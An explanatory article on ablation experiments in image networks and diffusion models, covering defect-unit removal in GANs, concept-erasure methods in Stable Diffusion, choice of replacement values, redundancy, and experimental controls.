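Generators sometimes produce obvious visual defects. The units responsible are worth removing, but segmentation masks can't identify them because a segmenter has no category for defects. In 2018, Bau and colleagues looked for these units by eye. They generated 1,000 pictures and inspected the ten that activated each unit most. A person took about ten minutes to pick out 20 of the layer's 512 units, choosing ones whose pictures had noticeable defects.

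To measure the effect of removing them, the researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. FID compares the average and spread of these numbers in real and generated pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ terms are the averages, and the Σ terms describe how the features vary, individually and together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real pictures, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones, the FID is (5 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. Lower values mean the generated pictures are statistically closer to real ones.

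The comparison used 50,000 real pictures and 10,000 generated ones that strongly activated the defect units.

| Units removed | FID | Share of judgments that preferred the changed picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | Not applicable |
| 20 defect units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Removing 20 random units as a control changed almost nothing, so the lower FID didn't come from a general effect of removing units, such as making the pictures smoother or simpler. The human judgments agree with the FID results, so the improvement wasn't only a quirk of FID.

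These figures apply to pictures in which the defect units were unusually active. A typical picture probably has fewer defects to remove, so the generator's overall improvement would be smaller. The choice of pictures also makes it hard to accept Bau and colleagues' claim that the repaired generator beats state-of-the-art GANs, since researchers normally calculate FID on an ordinary sample.

The researchers then tried to find defect units automatically by calculating a separate FID for each unit from the pictures that activate it most. The 20 units with the worst scores included ten of the 20 that people had picked by eye, whereas two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one unit on average. Removing the automatically chosen units also improved the pictures.

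### Channels in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, a later family of generators, makes it easier to adjust a single channel. The network calculates a scale for each channel from its random input, so a researcher can strengthen or weaken a channel across the whole picture by changing one number. In *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman looked for channels that affect only one part of the picture. They calculated which pixels would change if they adjusted a channel's scale slightly, and compared those pixels with regions marked by a segmentation network. Many of the channels they found control a single attribute of a face, such as part of the hair or the mouth. Network dissection instead compares segmented regions with the places where a unit is active. A good score in *StyleSpace Analysis* is therefore some evidence of what the channel causes, although a small adjustment doesn't show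 what would happen if the channel were switched off.

### Removing neurons from diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a prompt guides every step through cross-attention layers, which pass information from its words to each part of the picture.

Most of the relevant work on these models is on concept erasure, which aims to stop a model from producing something specific, such as nudity or an artist's style. Researchers in this area often say they have located the neurons for a concept, but they rarely choose those neurons by comparing activation maps with segmentation masks. They also use "neuron" for very different things.

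In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) selected neurons in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by their influence on the output. They generated a picture of a concept and used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to score how well the picture matched the concept's name. They then calculated how much a tiny change in each weight would change that score, and counted a weight as a concept neuron if its influence was more than two standard deviations above the average.

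This method found 23 neurons for "Van Gogh". When Mansi and colleagues set these neurons' activations to zero, the model no longer produced Van Gogh's style. But some unrelated pictures also got worse, including one of a realistic man. The researchers suggest that the neurons also carried information about other concepts.

The method found 14 neurons for "dog", but the model could still draw dogs after all 14 were switched off. The researchers conclude that information about dogs is spread across the whole network.

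Both results come from example pictures rather than rates measured over many prompts, so they show that these outcomes can happen but not how often. The selection method could also explain some of the damage. A neuron that strongly influences almost every picture will also influence the CLIP score for Van Gogh, even if it isn't specific to his style. Subtracting each neuron's influence on unrelated concepts would help exclude such neurons.

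The neuron counts also need caution because they depend heavily on the cut-off. In one test, the method found 34 neurons with a cut-off of one standard deviation, 15 with two and 7 with three. What counts as a neuron is also unclear. Mansi and colleagues define it as a single weight, but the cross-attention layers contain millions of weights, and we would expect far more than 15 of them to be two standard deviations above the average. The counts may refer to larger groups of weights.

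Because switching neurons off was not enough, the researchers retrained the selected weights instead. Erasing a concept this way tends to damage concepts close to it. When they erased "dog" without protecting other concepts, the model also became worse at drawing cats, while mountains and rocks were unaffected. When they erased Van Gogh's style, a score for the presence of the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, but the score for the other things named in the prompts also fell, from 0.933 to 0.817. The losses were mostly in things Van Gogh often painted, such as roses, flowers and trees.

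### How much removal damages other pictures

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure more concepts, but they work with much larger parts of the model. Each of their "Unit Neurons" is a whole linear module, which is a matrix of weights that may contain millions of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 264 such modules.

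To choose modules for a concept, they run the model once with a prompt that names the concept and once with an empty prompt. They record each module's activity at every step and average the results over 60 random starting points. They count a module as responsive to the concept if its activity over time in the first run is not significantly correlated with its activity in the second. This selected six modules for both "church" and "parachute".

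Li and colleagues tested several ways of changing the selected modules on six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a kind of fish). The erasure rate is the share of pictures in which an automatic detector doesn't find the concept even though the prompt asks for it. They measured general damage by using CLIPScore to rate how well pictures matched 200 ordinary captions.

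| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average erasure rate | CLIPScore on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.17% | 25.75 |
| Set the selected modules' weights to zero | 87.50% | 21.47 |
| Replace the selected modules' outputs with those for an empty prompt | 83.33% | 17.45 |
| Retrain the selected modules | 96.83% | 24.57 |
| Retrain the same number of random modules | 67.11% | 25.09 |
| Remove individual weights (ConceptPrune) | 88.17% | 25.56 |

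Setting the selected weights to zero removed the concept from most pictures, but the pictures also matched ordinary captions much worse. Part of the erasure may come from general damage, because a detector won't find a church in a picture that no longer shows anything clearly. The table has no result for setting random modules to zero, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

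The retraining results are also weak evidence about where a concept is located, because retraining random modules erased the concept from about two-thirds of the pictures. Retraining the selected modules worked considerably better, so the selection was useful, but retraining can stop a model from drawing churches by changing parts that had no special role in drawing them.

ConceptPrune, an earlier method, is the closest of these to ordinary ablation. It compares how much individual weights contribute with and without the concept in the prompt, then removes the weights most associated with the concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it erased about as much as setting whole modules to zero, with almost no loss in CLIPScore. For parachutes, it changed 0.09% of the model's parameters and reached an erasure rate of 93.5%. Deleting a small part of a diffusion model can therefore remove a concrete object,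 even though removing the 14 "dog" neurons failed.

The same approach did much worse in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to this model and got a higher erasure rate, 97.75%, but CLIPScore fell from 25.37 to 15.16. The pictures had lost most of their connection to their captions, so the test provides little evidence about whether the deleted weights were specific to the concepts.

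### Overlap between concepts

Li and colleagues also tested whether different concepts use the same modules. They selected a set of modules for each of 40 concepts from seven categories and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of sets. This is the same ratio as IoU, but it counts modules instead of pixels. Two sets of six modules that share five have a similarity of 5/7, or 0.71.

That is also the highest value Li and colleagues report for concepts from different categories. The building concepts had fairly similar sets of modules, while the overlap within other categories varied. They conclude that removing the modules for one concept could affect other concepts, and give this as a reason to retrain modules instead of setting their weights to zero.

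An overlap of 0.71 is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of six modules from 264 would usually share none. However, some of the overlap may come from the selection method, which compares every concept prompt with an empty prompt. A module that responds to any text could therefore be selected for many unrelated concepts. Comparing each prompt with other prompts would help to identify which modules respond to churches specifically.

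The sets are also somewhat unstable. For "parachute", Li and colleagues repeated the selection with fewer random starting points and compared the result with the set from all 60.

| Starting points used | Average similarity to the set from all 60 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.83 |

With 30 starting points, the set for "parachute" was only slightly more similar to its final version than the most similar sets from different categories were to each other. A small difference between two concepts' sets could therefore be due to chance, as could part of their overlap.

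### Erasure with sparse-autoencoder features

If one neuron contributes to several concepts, the features learned by a sparse autoencoder might be better targets for removal. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, tested this mainly on SDXL-Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one to four steps. They used existing sparse autoencoders trained on four of the model's cross-attention blocks.

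They chose features by comparing prompts that contain a concept with prompts that don't. The score of feature f is

S(f) = μ_c(f) / Σ μ_c − μ_¬c(f) / Σ μ_¬c

where μ_c(f) is the feature's average activation on prompts with the concept, μ_¬c(f) is its average on the other prompts, and each sum covers all the features in the block. If a feature accounts for 6% of the block's total activation on church prompts and 1% on other prompts, its score is 0.05. The subtraction gives a low score to features that are equally active on everything, which the method of Mansi and colleagues doesn't do. The researchers then pick the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and keep every feature in that block with at least 20% of the highest score.

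Suppressing a single feature was enough to remove nudity in their example. For "church", they suppressed each of the five most active features separately, and no single suppression removed the church completely, so this concept too seems to be split among several features.

The full method multiplies a feature's activation by a negative number instead of setting it to zero. If the highest-scoring feature gets a factor of −2, an activation of 3 becomes −6, and a feature with half that score gets a factor of −1. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it pushes the picture away from the concept. If the concept disappears, we know that the feature's direction can control it, but not that the feature is necessary for drawing it. Xiahou and colleagues also found that strong suppression could distort the picture or harm unrelated content, while weak suppression left more of the concept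 behind.

They then retrain the chosen block to reproduce the altered outputs for prompts that include the concept and its original outputs for other prompts. The finished model no longer needs the sparse autoencoder. When the model generated pictures in one step, they report that the erasure success rate was on average 36.34 percentage points higher than the best competing method's across four concepts. They caution that classifier results used to check for erased concepts don't always match what people see.

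Another method, SAeUron, suppresses sparse-autoencoder features while the model generates each picture. Li and colleagues compared it with other methods for erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also measured how often erasing his style removed five other artists' styles and five unrelated objects, such as apples and bicycles.

| Method | Van Gogh's style missing | Other artists' styles missing | Unrelated objects missing |
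|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 39.2% | 0.9% |
| SAeUron | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Retraining selected modules | 100% | 22.8% | 3.0% |

SAeUron removed Van Gogh's style from every picture, but it also removed every unrelated object. This failure could have come from poor settings, and the testers were developing a competing method, so the result isn't reliable evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. ConceptPrune left unrelated objects almost untouched but damaged other artists' styles, much as retraining for "dog" damaged images of cats. Checking only distant concepts such as bicycles would have missed that damage.

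## What an ablation result can and cannot prove

An ablation experiment shows exactly what a network outputs for a given image when researchers hold one unit at a fixed value. They usually want to know something broader, such as whether the unit's function is to detect airplanes. A change in the output doesn't establish that by itself.

A unit that outputs 5 at every position of every image carries no information about any image and only adds a constant to every sum in the next layer. Setting it to zero could still ruin the network's accuracy, because all those sums would shift. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) suggests removing a unit by passing its average value on to the next layer instead, which would change nothing for this unit.

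Removing units can also improve the output. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters in each convolutional layer of a VGG-19, and some removals raised accuracy in some layers. A unit can therefore affect a class by interfering with its classification.

### Choosing the replacement value

Most of the experiments on image networks replace a unit's output with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives, also in language models. The main ones work equally well for the channels of an image network.

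| Replacement | Value the unit gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every image | The unit may rarely or never be zero |
| Mean | Its average over many images | The unit may rarely be near its average |
| Resampling | Its value on another image, chosen at random | It can add false information |
| Optimised constant | The constant that harms performance least | Researchers have to fit it, ideally on separate images |

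Zero is a poor choice for a unit that is always active. Suppose unit a always outputs between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10, and unit b outputs between 0 and 4. A unit in the next layer computes

ReLU(2a + b − 20)

In the intact network, the sum inside the brackets ranges from −4 to 8. Setting a to zero shifts that range to −20 to −16. The later unit never receives such sums in normal use, and ReLU turns them all into zero. Removing a therefore also blocks b, so a seems responsible for everything b contributes. Setting a to its mean of 10 instead makes the later unit output b.

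Setting a ReLU unit to zero is much less disruptive if the unit usually outputs zero anyway. Suppose an airplane unit outputs 10 on the 5 images in 100 that show an airplane, and 0 on the rest. Setting it to zero changes its output on only those 5 images, and gives it its most common value there. Setting it to its mean, 0.5, would change its output on all 100 images to a value it never normally produces. Even zero can create an unusual combination of activations, because other airplane units stay active on the airplane images.

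The two replacements also test different things. For this unit, zero indicates that there is no airplane, while the mean gives later layers no information about whether there is one. Zero is the natural choice for removing trees from a generated picture. A mean calculated separately for each position complicates the test because it preserves the average layout. A grass unit, for example, would still be more active at the bottom of the picture.

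Where the zero is applied in the calculation also matters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* sets the weights and bias of a unit's filter to zero, which makes the unit output zero in an AlexNet without batch normalization. In a ResNet, batch normalization comes after the filter and adds its own constants, so the unit may output a nonzero constant unless the experimenter resets those too.

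### How much the choice changes the result

Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their mean activation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ablated growing sets of units and calculated the mean separately for each position in a unit's map. Using the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in their other experiments.

This is surprising, because there is a good argument for the mean. Let a_s be the unit's activation on image s and c the constant that replaces it. For small changes, the average rise in the loss over n images is roughly

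(1/n) Σ [ g_s (c − a_s) + ½h (c − a_s)² ]

where g_s is how steeply the loss changes with the unit's activation on that image, and h is how sharply it curves. If every g_s is zero and h is the same for all images, the best constant is the mean, and the damage is ½h times the variance of the unit's activations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a similar result and notes that the slopes are approximately zero in well-trained networks.

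Morcos and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this argument, because removing many units at once is not a small change. The extra damage from setting units to their mean rather than zero may arise because a usually silent unit is already at zero on most images, while the mean is slightly wrong on nearly all of them. Those small errors could add up over many units.

The formula also implies that units whose activations barely vary are safe to remove. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses this to shrink networks. It deletes low-variance units and adds each unit's mean activation, multiplied by its outgoing weights, to the next layer's constants. In the ReLU example above, deleting unit *a* this way would change the constant from −20 to 0.

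*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) tested register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch of the image. Setting them to zero changed the network's attention patterns more and more in later layers, while replacing them with their means largely preserved the patterns. The study also replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance, and with real register values shuffled between images. Shuffling is particularly useful because it gives later layers realistic values that carry no information about the image being processed.

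The register experiment replaced whole tokens, so it doesn't show what would happen with single channels. But it fits the explanation that setting activations to zero does more harm when their usual values are far from zero. Language models show a similar pattern. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much performance fell under each replacement in seven models. In the five models whose average activations were close to zero, the drops from zero and mean replacement had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

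Zero is a reasonable default replacement for the activity of units after a ReLU that match fairly rare objects. For other units, a result is more convincing if it holds with several replacements. An optimised constant is especially informative when the damage remains large. No other constant would have done better on the images used to fit it, so the network must depend on how the unit's activity varies between images or between places within an image.

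### Redundancy, necessity and sufficiency

Even with an ideal replacement value, removing units one at a time can give the wrong impression of what each contributes. For example, units a and b might both have an activation of 5 in two networks that combine them differently. One network outputs the larger activation, and the other outputs "yes" if their sum is at least 7.

| Units removed | max(a, b) | Is a + b at least 7? |
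|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes |
| a | 5 | No |
| b | 5 | No |
| Both | 0 | No |

The effects of removing units one at a time can't be added up to find how much each unit contributes. In the max network, removing either unit changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both destroys the output. In the sum network, removing either unit destroys the output, so each looks responsible for all of it.

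A unit is necessary for an output if removing the unit removes the output. It is sufficient if the output remains when the other units in the layer are removed. Either unit is sufficient in the max network, so neither is necessary. The sum network requires both, so each unit is necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary ablation tests only necessity, and the result can depend on the replacement value. If a's mean over all images is 2.5, replacing a with that mean instead of zero gives a sum of 7.5, so the sum network still outputs "yes".

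To test whether a set of units is sufficient, researchers can remove every other unit in the layer. Bau and colleagues did this for ski resorts, keeping 20 units and removing the other 492, and the network kept most of its accuracy on ski resorts. This is more informative than a collapse would have been, because removing so many units puts the later layers in a very unusual state, which could itself have caused a collapse. Insertion tests a weaker kind of sufficiency, because the rest of the layer stays active and can determine the result. For example, door units produce a door on a wall but not in the sky.

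Trained networks can have the kind of redundancy found in the max network. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout, which switched off 10%, 20% or 30% of the units at random during training. The networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost almost no accuracy on the training images until the share of units removed reached the share dropped during training. Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a network could withstand dropout by copying information into just enough other units. Removing one unit at a time from such a network would make each unit look unimportant, even though the network depends heavily on them as a group.

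Testing every group of units is impractical. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging unit at each step, can miss duplicates. In the max network, removing either unit alone has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing either one. Choosing units by their match with an object helps, because two duplicate tree units have the same activation maps and therefore the same IoU. Removing all the units with a high IoU for trees will remove both.

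Retraining after a removal tests whether the rest of the network can learn to compensate. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* divided the weights of several networks into ten bands by size, removed one band at a time and retrained for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, two ResNets recovered from the loss of any band except the one with the largest weights. After losing that band, their accuracy remained at about 10%, which is chance. This failure to recover is hard to interpret because a ResNet that starts from random weights normally gets far above chance on CIFAR-10 within 20 epochs. The removal may have disrupted training itself rather than deleted irreplaceable information.

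### How researchers choose the units

How researchers choose units to remove also affects what an ablation experiment can show about matching units. In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose the units whose removal did the most damage, then looked at their labels. This can show that many of those units match objects, but not that removing object-matching units tends to do damage.

Suppose, for example, that 30 of the 512 units match snow, mountains, trees or houses, and that four of them lower accuracy on ski resorts the most when units are removed individually. The labels of those four would look convincing, but removing any of the other 26 might have no effect. A direct test would remove all the snow units together, including those that do little damage alone, and measure accuracy on ski resorts.

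It is also easy to use units' labels to explain an ablation result once the result is known. Units for sky, people or fences would have seemed sensible for ski resorts too. One way to avoid this problem is to predict the result first, as in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, where a model used a unit's IoU scores to predict which class its removal would damage most.

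The tree experiment in the church generator can test whether units that match trees also help produce them, because Bau and colleagues chose 20 units by their IoU with trees before measuring the effect of removing them. If the units played no part in producing trees, the number of tree pixels might have barely changed, so the large drop is direct evidence that they help produce them. The search in *GAN Dissection* is less useful for this question because it selects units for their effect on the output and uses IoU only as a starting point.

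Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend stating in advance what result would count against a hypothesis. They cite the GAN experiments as a good example, because if certain units control windows or people, changing them should change the picture in a specific way. They consider it much weaker to show only that some units are active where those objects appear.

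Their example is units that respond to curves. If single units are necessary for the best accuracy, removing a curve unit should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a unit more selective for curves should reduce it more. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a weighted combination that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing single units.

Ablating single units and combinations of units is a good way to test which better represents a concept, but the comparison needs care. Researchers can fit a combination to the concept, but they can only choose single units from those the network already has. The combination may also account for more of the layer's activity, so removing it could do more damage for that reason alone. Comparing it with other combinations that account for the same amount of activity would help.

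### Controls

The simplest control is to remove random sets with the same number of units. In the language-model study of syntactic agreement, replacing the selected units with their means lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Nearly three-quarters of the drop therefore had little to do with which units the researchers selected.

Comparing the chosen set with one random set is not enough, because the random set's effect could be unusually large or small. With 99 random sets, a researcher can rank the chosen set against them. If choosing by IoU were no better than choosing at random, the chosen set would have a one in 100 chance of doing the most damage.

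The random-unit control in *GAN Dissection* also helps with the problem of unusual states, since setting 20 random units in that layer to zero left picture quality almost unchanged. However, this control was part of the test on visual defects, and the main tree result has no similar comparison with random units.

Random sets of units can also be a weak control. Removing a unit changes a sum in the next layer by the unit's activation times its outgoing weight. With a weight of 0.5, removing a unit with an activation of 10 changes the sum by 5, while removing one with an activation of 0.2 changes it by only 0.1. If tree units are more active than most, removing them could do more damage than removing a random set simply because of their higher activity. A fairer control would pair each tree unit with a unit that has similar average activity and weights but doesn't match trees.

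Matching on weights could also change how we read older results, since removing units with larger filter weights tends to do more damage. Morcos and colleagues found that more selective units in their CIFAR-10 network tended to have smaller filter weights, which might partly explain why removing them did less damage. Weight size can't explain the similar result in their ImageNet network, where it was unrelated to selectivity.

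Researchers also need to measure the damage on images they did not use to choose the units. Suppose chance adds an error of about 2 percentage points to each measurement of a class's accuracy. Even if none of a layer's 512 units had any real effect, the most damaging one would appear to lower accuracy by about 6 points. Measuring again on new images would usually show that most of this drop was noise.

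Showing that units are specific to one object or class requires measuring how their removal affects others. If removing "tree units" halved the number of building pixels as well as tree pixels, the name would be misleading. The comparison should include related classes such as bushes and grass, which are more likely to be affected than distant ones.

### When one segmenter does everything

In the generator experiments, the same reference segmenter helps choose the units and later counts the objects, so its mistakes can affect both steps in the same direction.

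Suppose the segmenter marks 10% of the pixels in a set of church pictures as trees, but 6% are trees and 4% are hedges. A unit that matches the hedges perfectly would have an IoU of 0.4 for "tree", which would rank it among the best tree units. If removing such units erased every hedge, the number of pixels marked as trees would fall by 40%, even though every real tree would still be there.

*GAN Dissection*'s search for the most effective units may be more prone to this problem, because it adjusts the units to change the segmenter's results as much as possible. The search could favour units that change how the segmenter labels a tree over units that remove the tree. Ablation can make the problem worse by producing unrealistic pictures, on which the segmenter is less reliable.

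A second segmenter would be a useful check, but it might make the same mistakes if it learned from the same photographs. People could instead mark the trees in a sample of pictures without knowing which ones the researchers had altered. This would be feasible, since Bau and colleagues collected 20,000 human judgments of realism for the test on defect units. In the classifier experiments, the scene labels used to measure accuracy don't come from the segmenter, so the segmenter's errors can affect a unit's label but not the measured drop in accuracy.

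### Whether the network needed to learn the units

Leavitt and Morcos object that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned its other weights with that unit present. Ablation can therefore show that the finished network depends on the unit, but not that training had to produce a unit like it, and better controls can't change this.

Two networks could recognise forests equally well even if one has a single tree unit and the other spreads the same information over 50 units. Removing the tree unit might destroy the first network's ability to recognise forests, but the second network recognises them without such a unit, so it isn't necessary for the task. Ablation also can't show whether more selective units would help a network. Because of these two limits, Leavitt and Morcos ran training experiments in which they penalised or rewarded selectivity.

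This is a strong argument against the general claim that networks need object detectors, but a much weaker one against claims about a particular network. A network trained with a penalty on selectivity has different weights throughout, so we can't infer from its accuracy how the original network reaches its answers. An ablation experiment keeps the image and all the other weights the same, so we know the intervention caused any change in the output, even if we still have to work out why.

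Ablation is also the more practical test when a network is too expensive to retrain. Some uses of ablation don't depend on whether the network had to learn the units. For example, removing the 20 defect units made a generator's pictures more realistic, which is useful even if another generator could have learned to draw without them.
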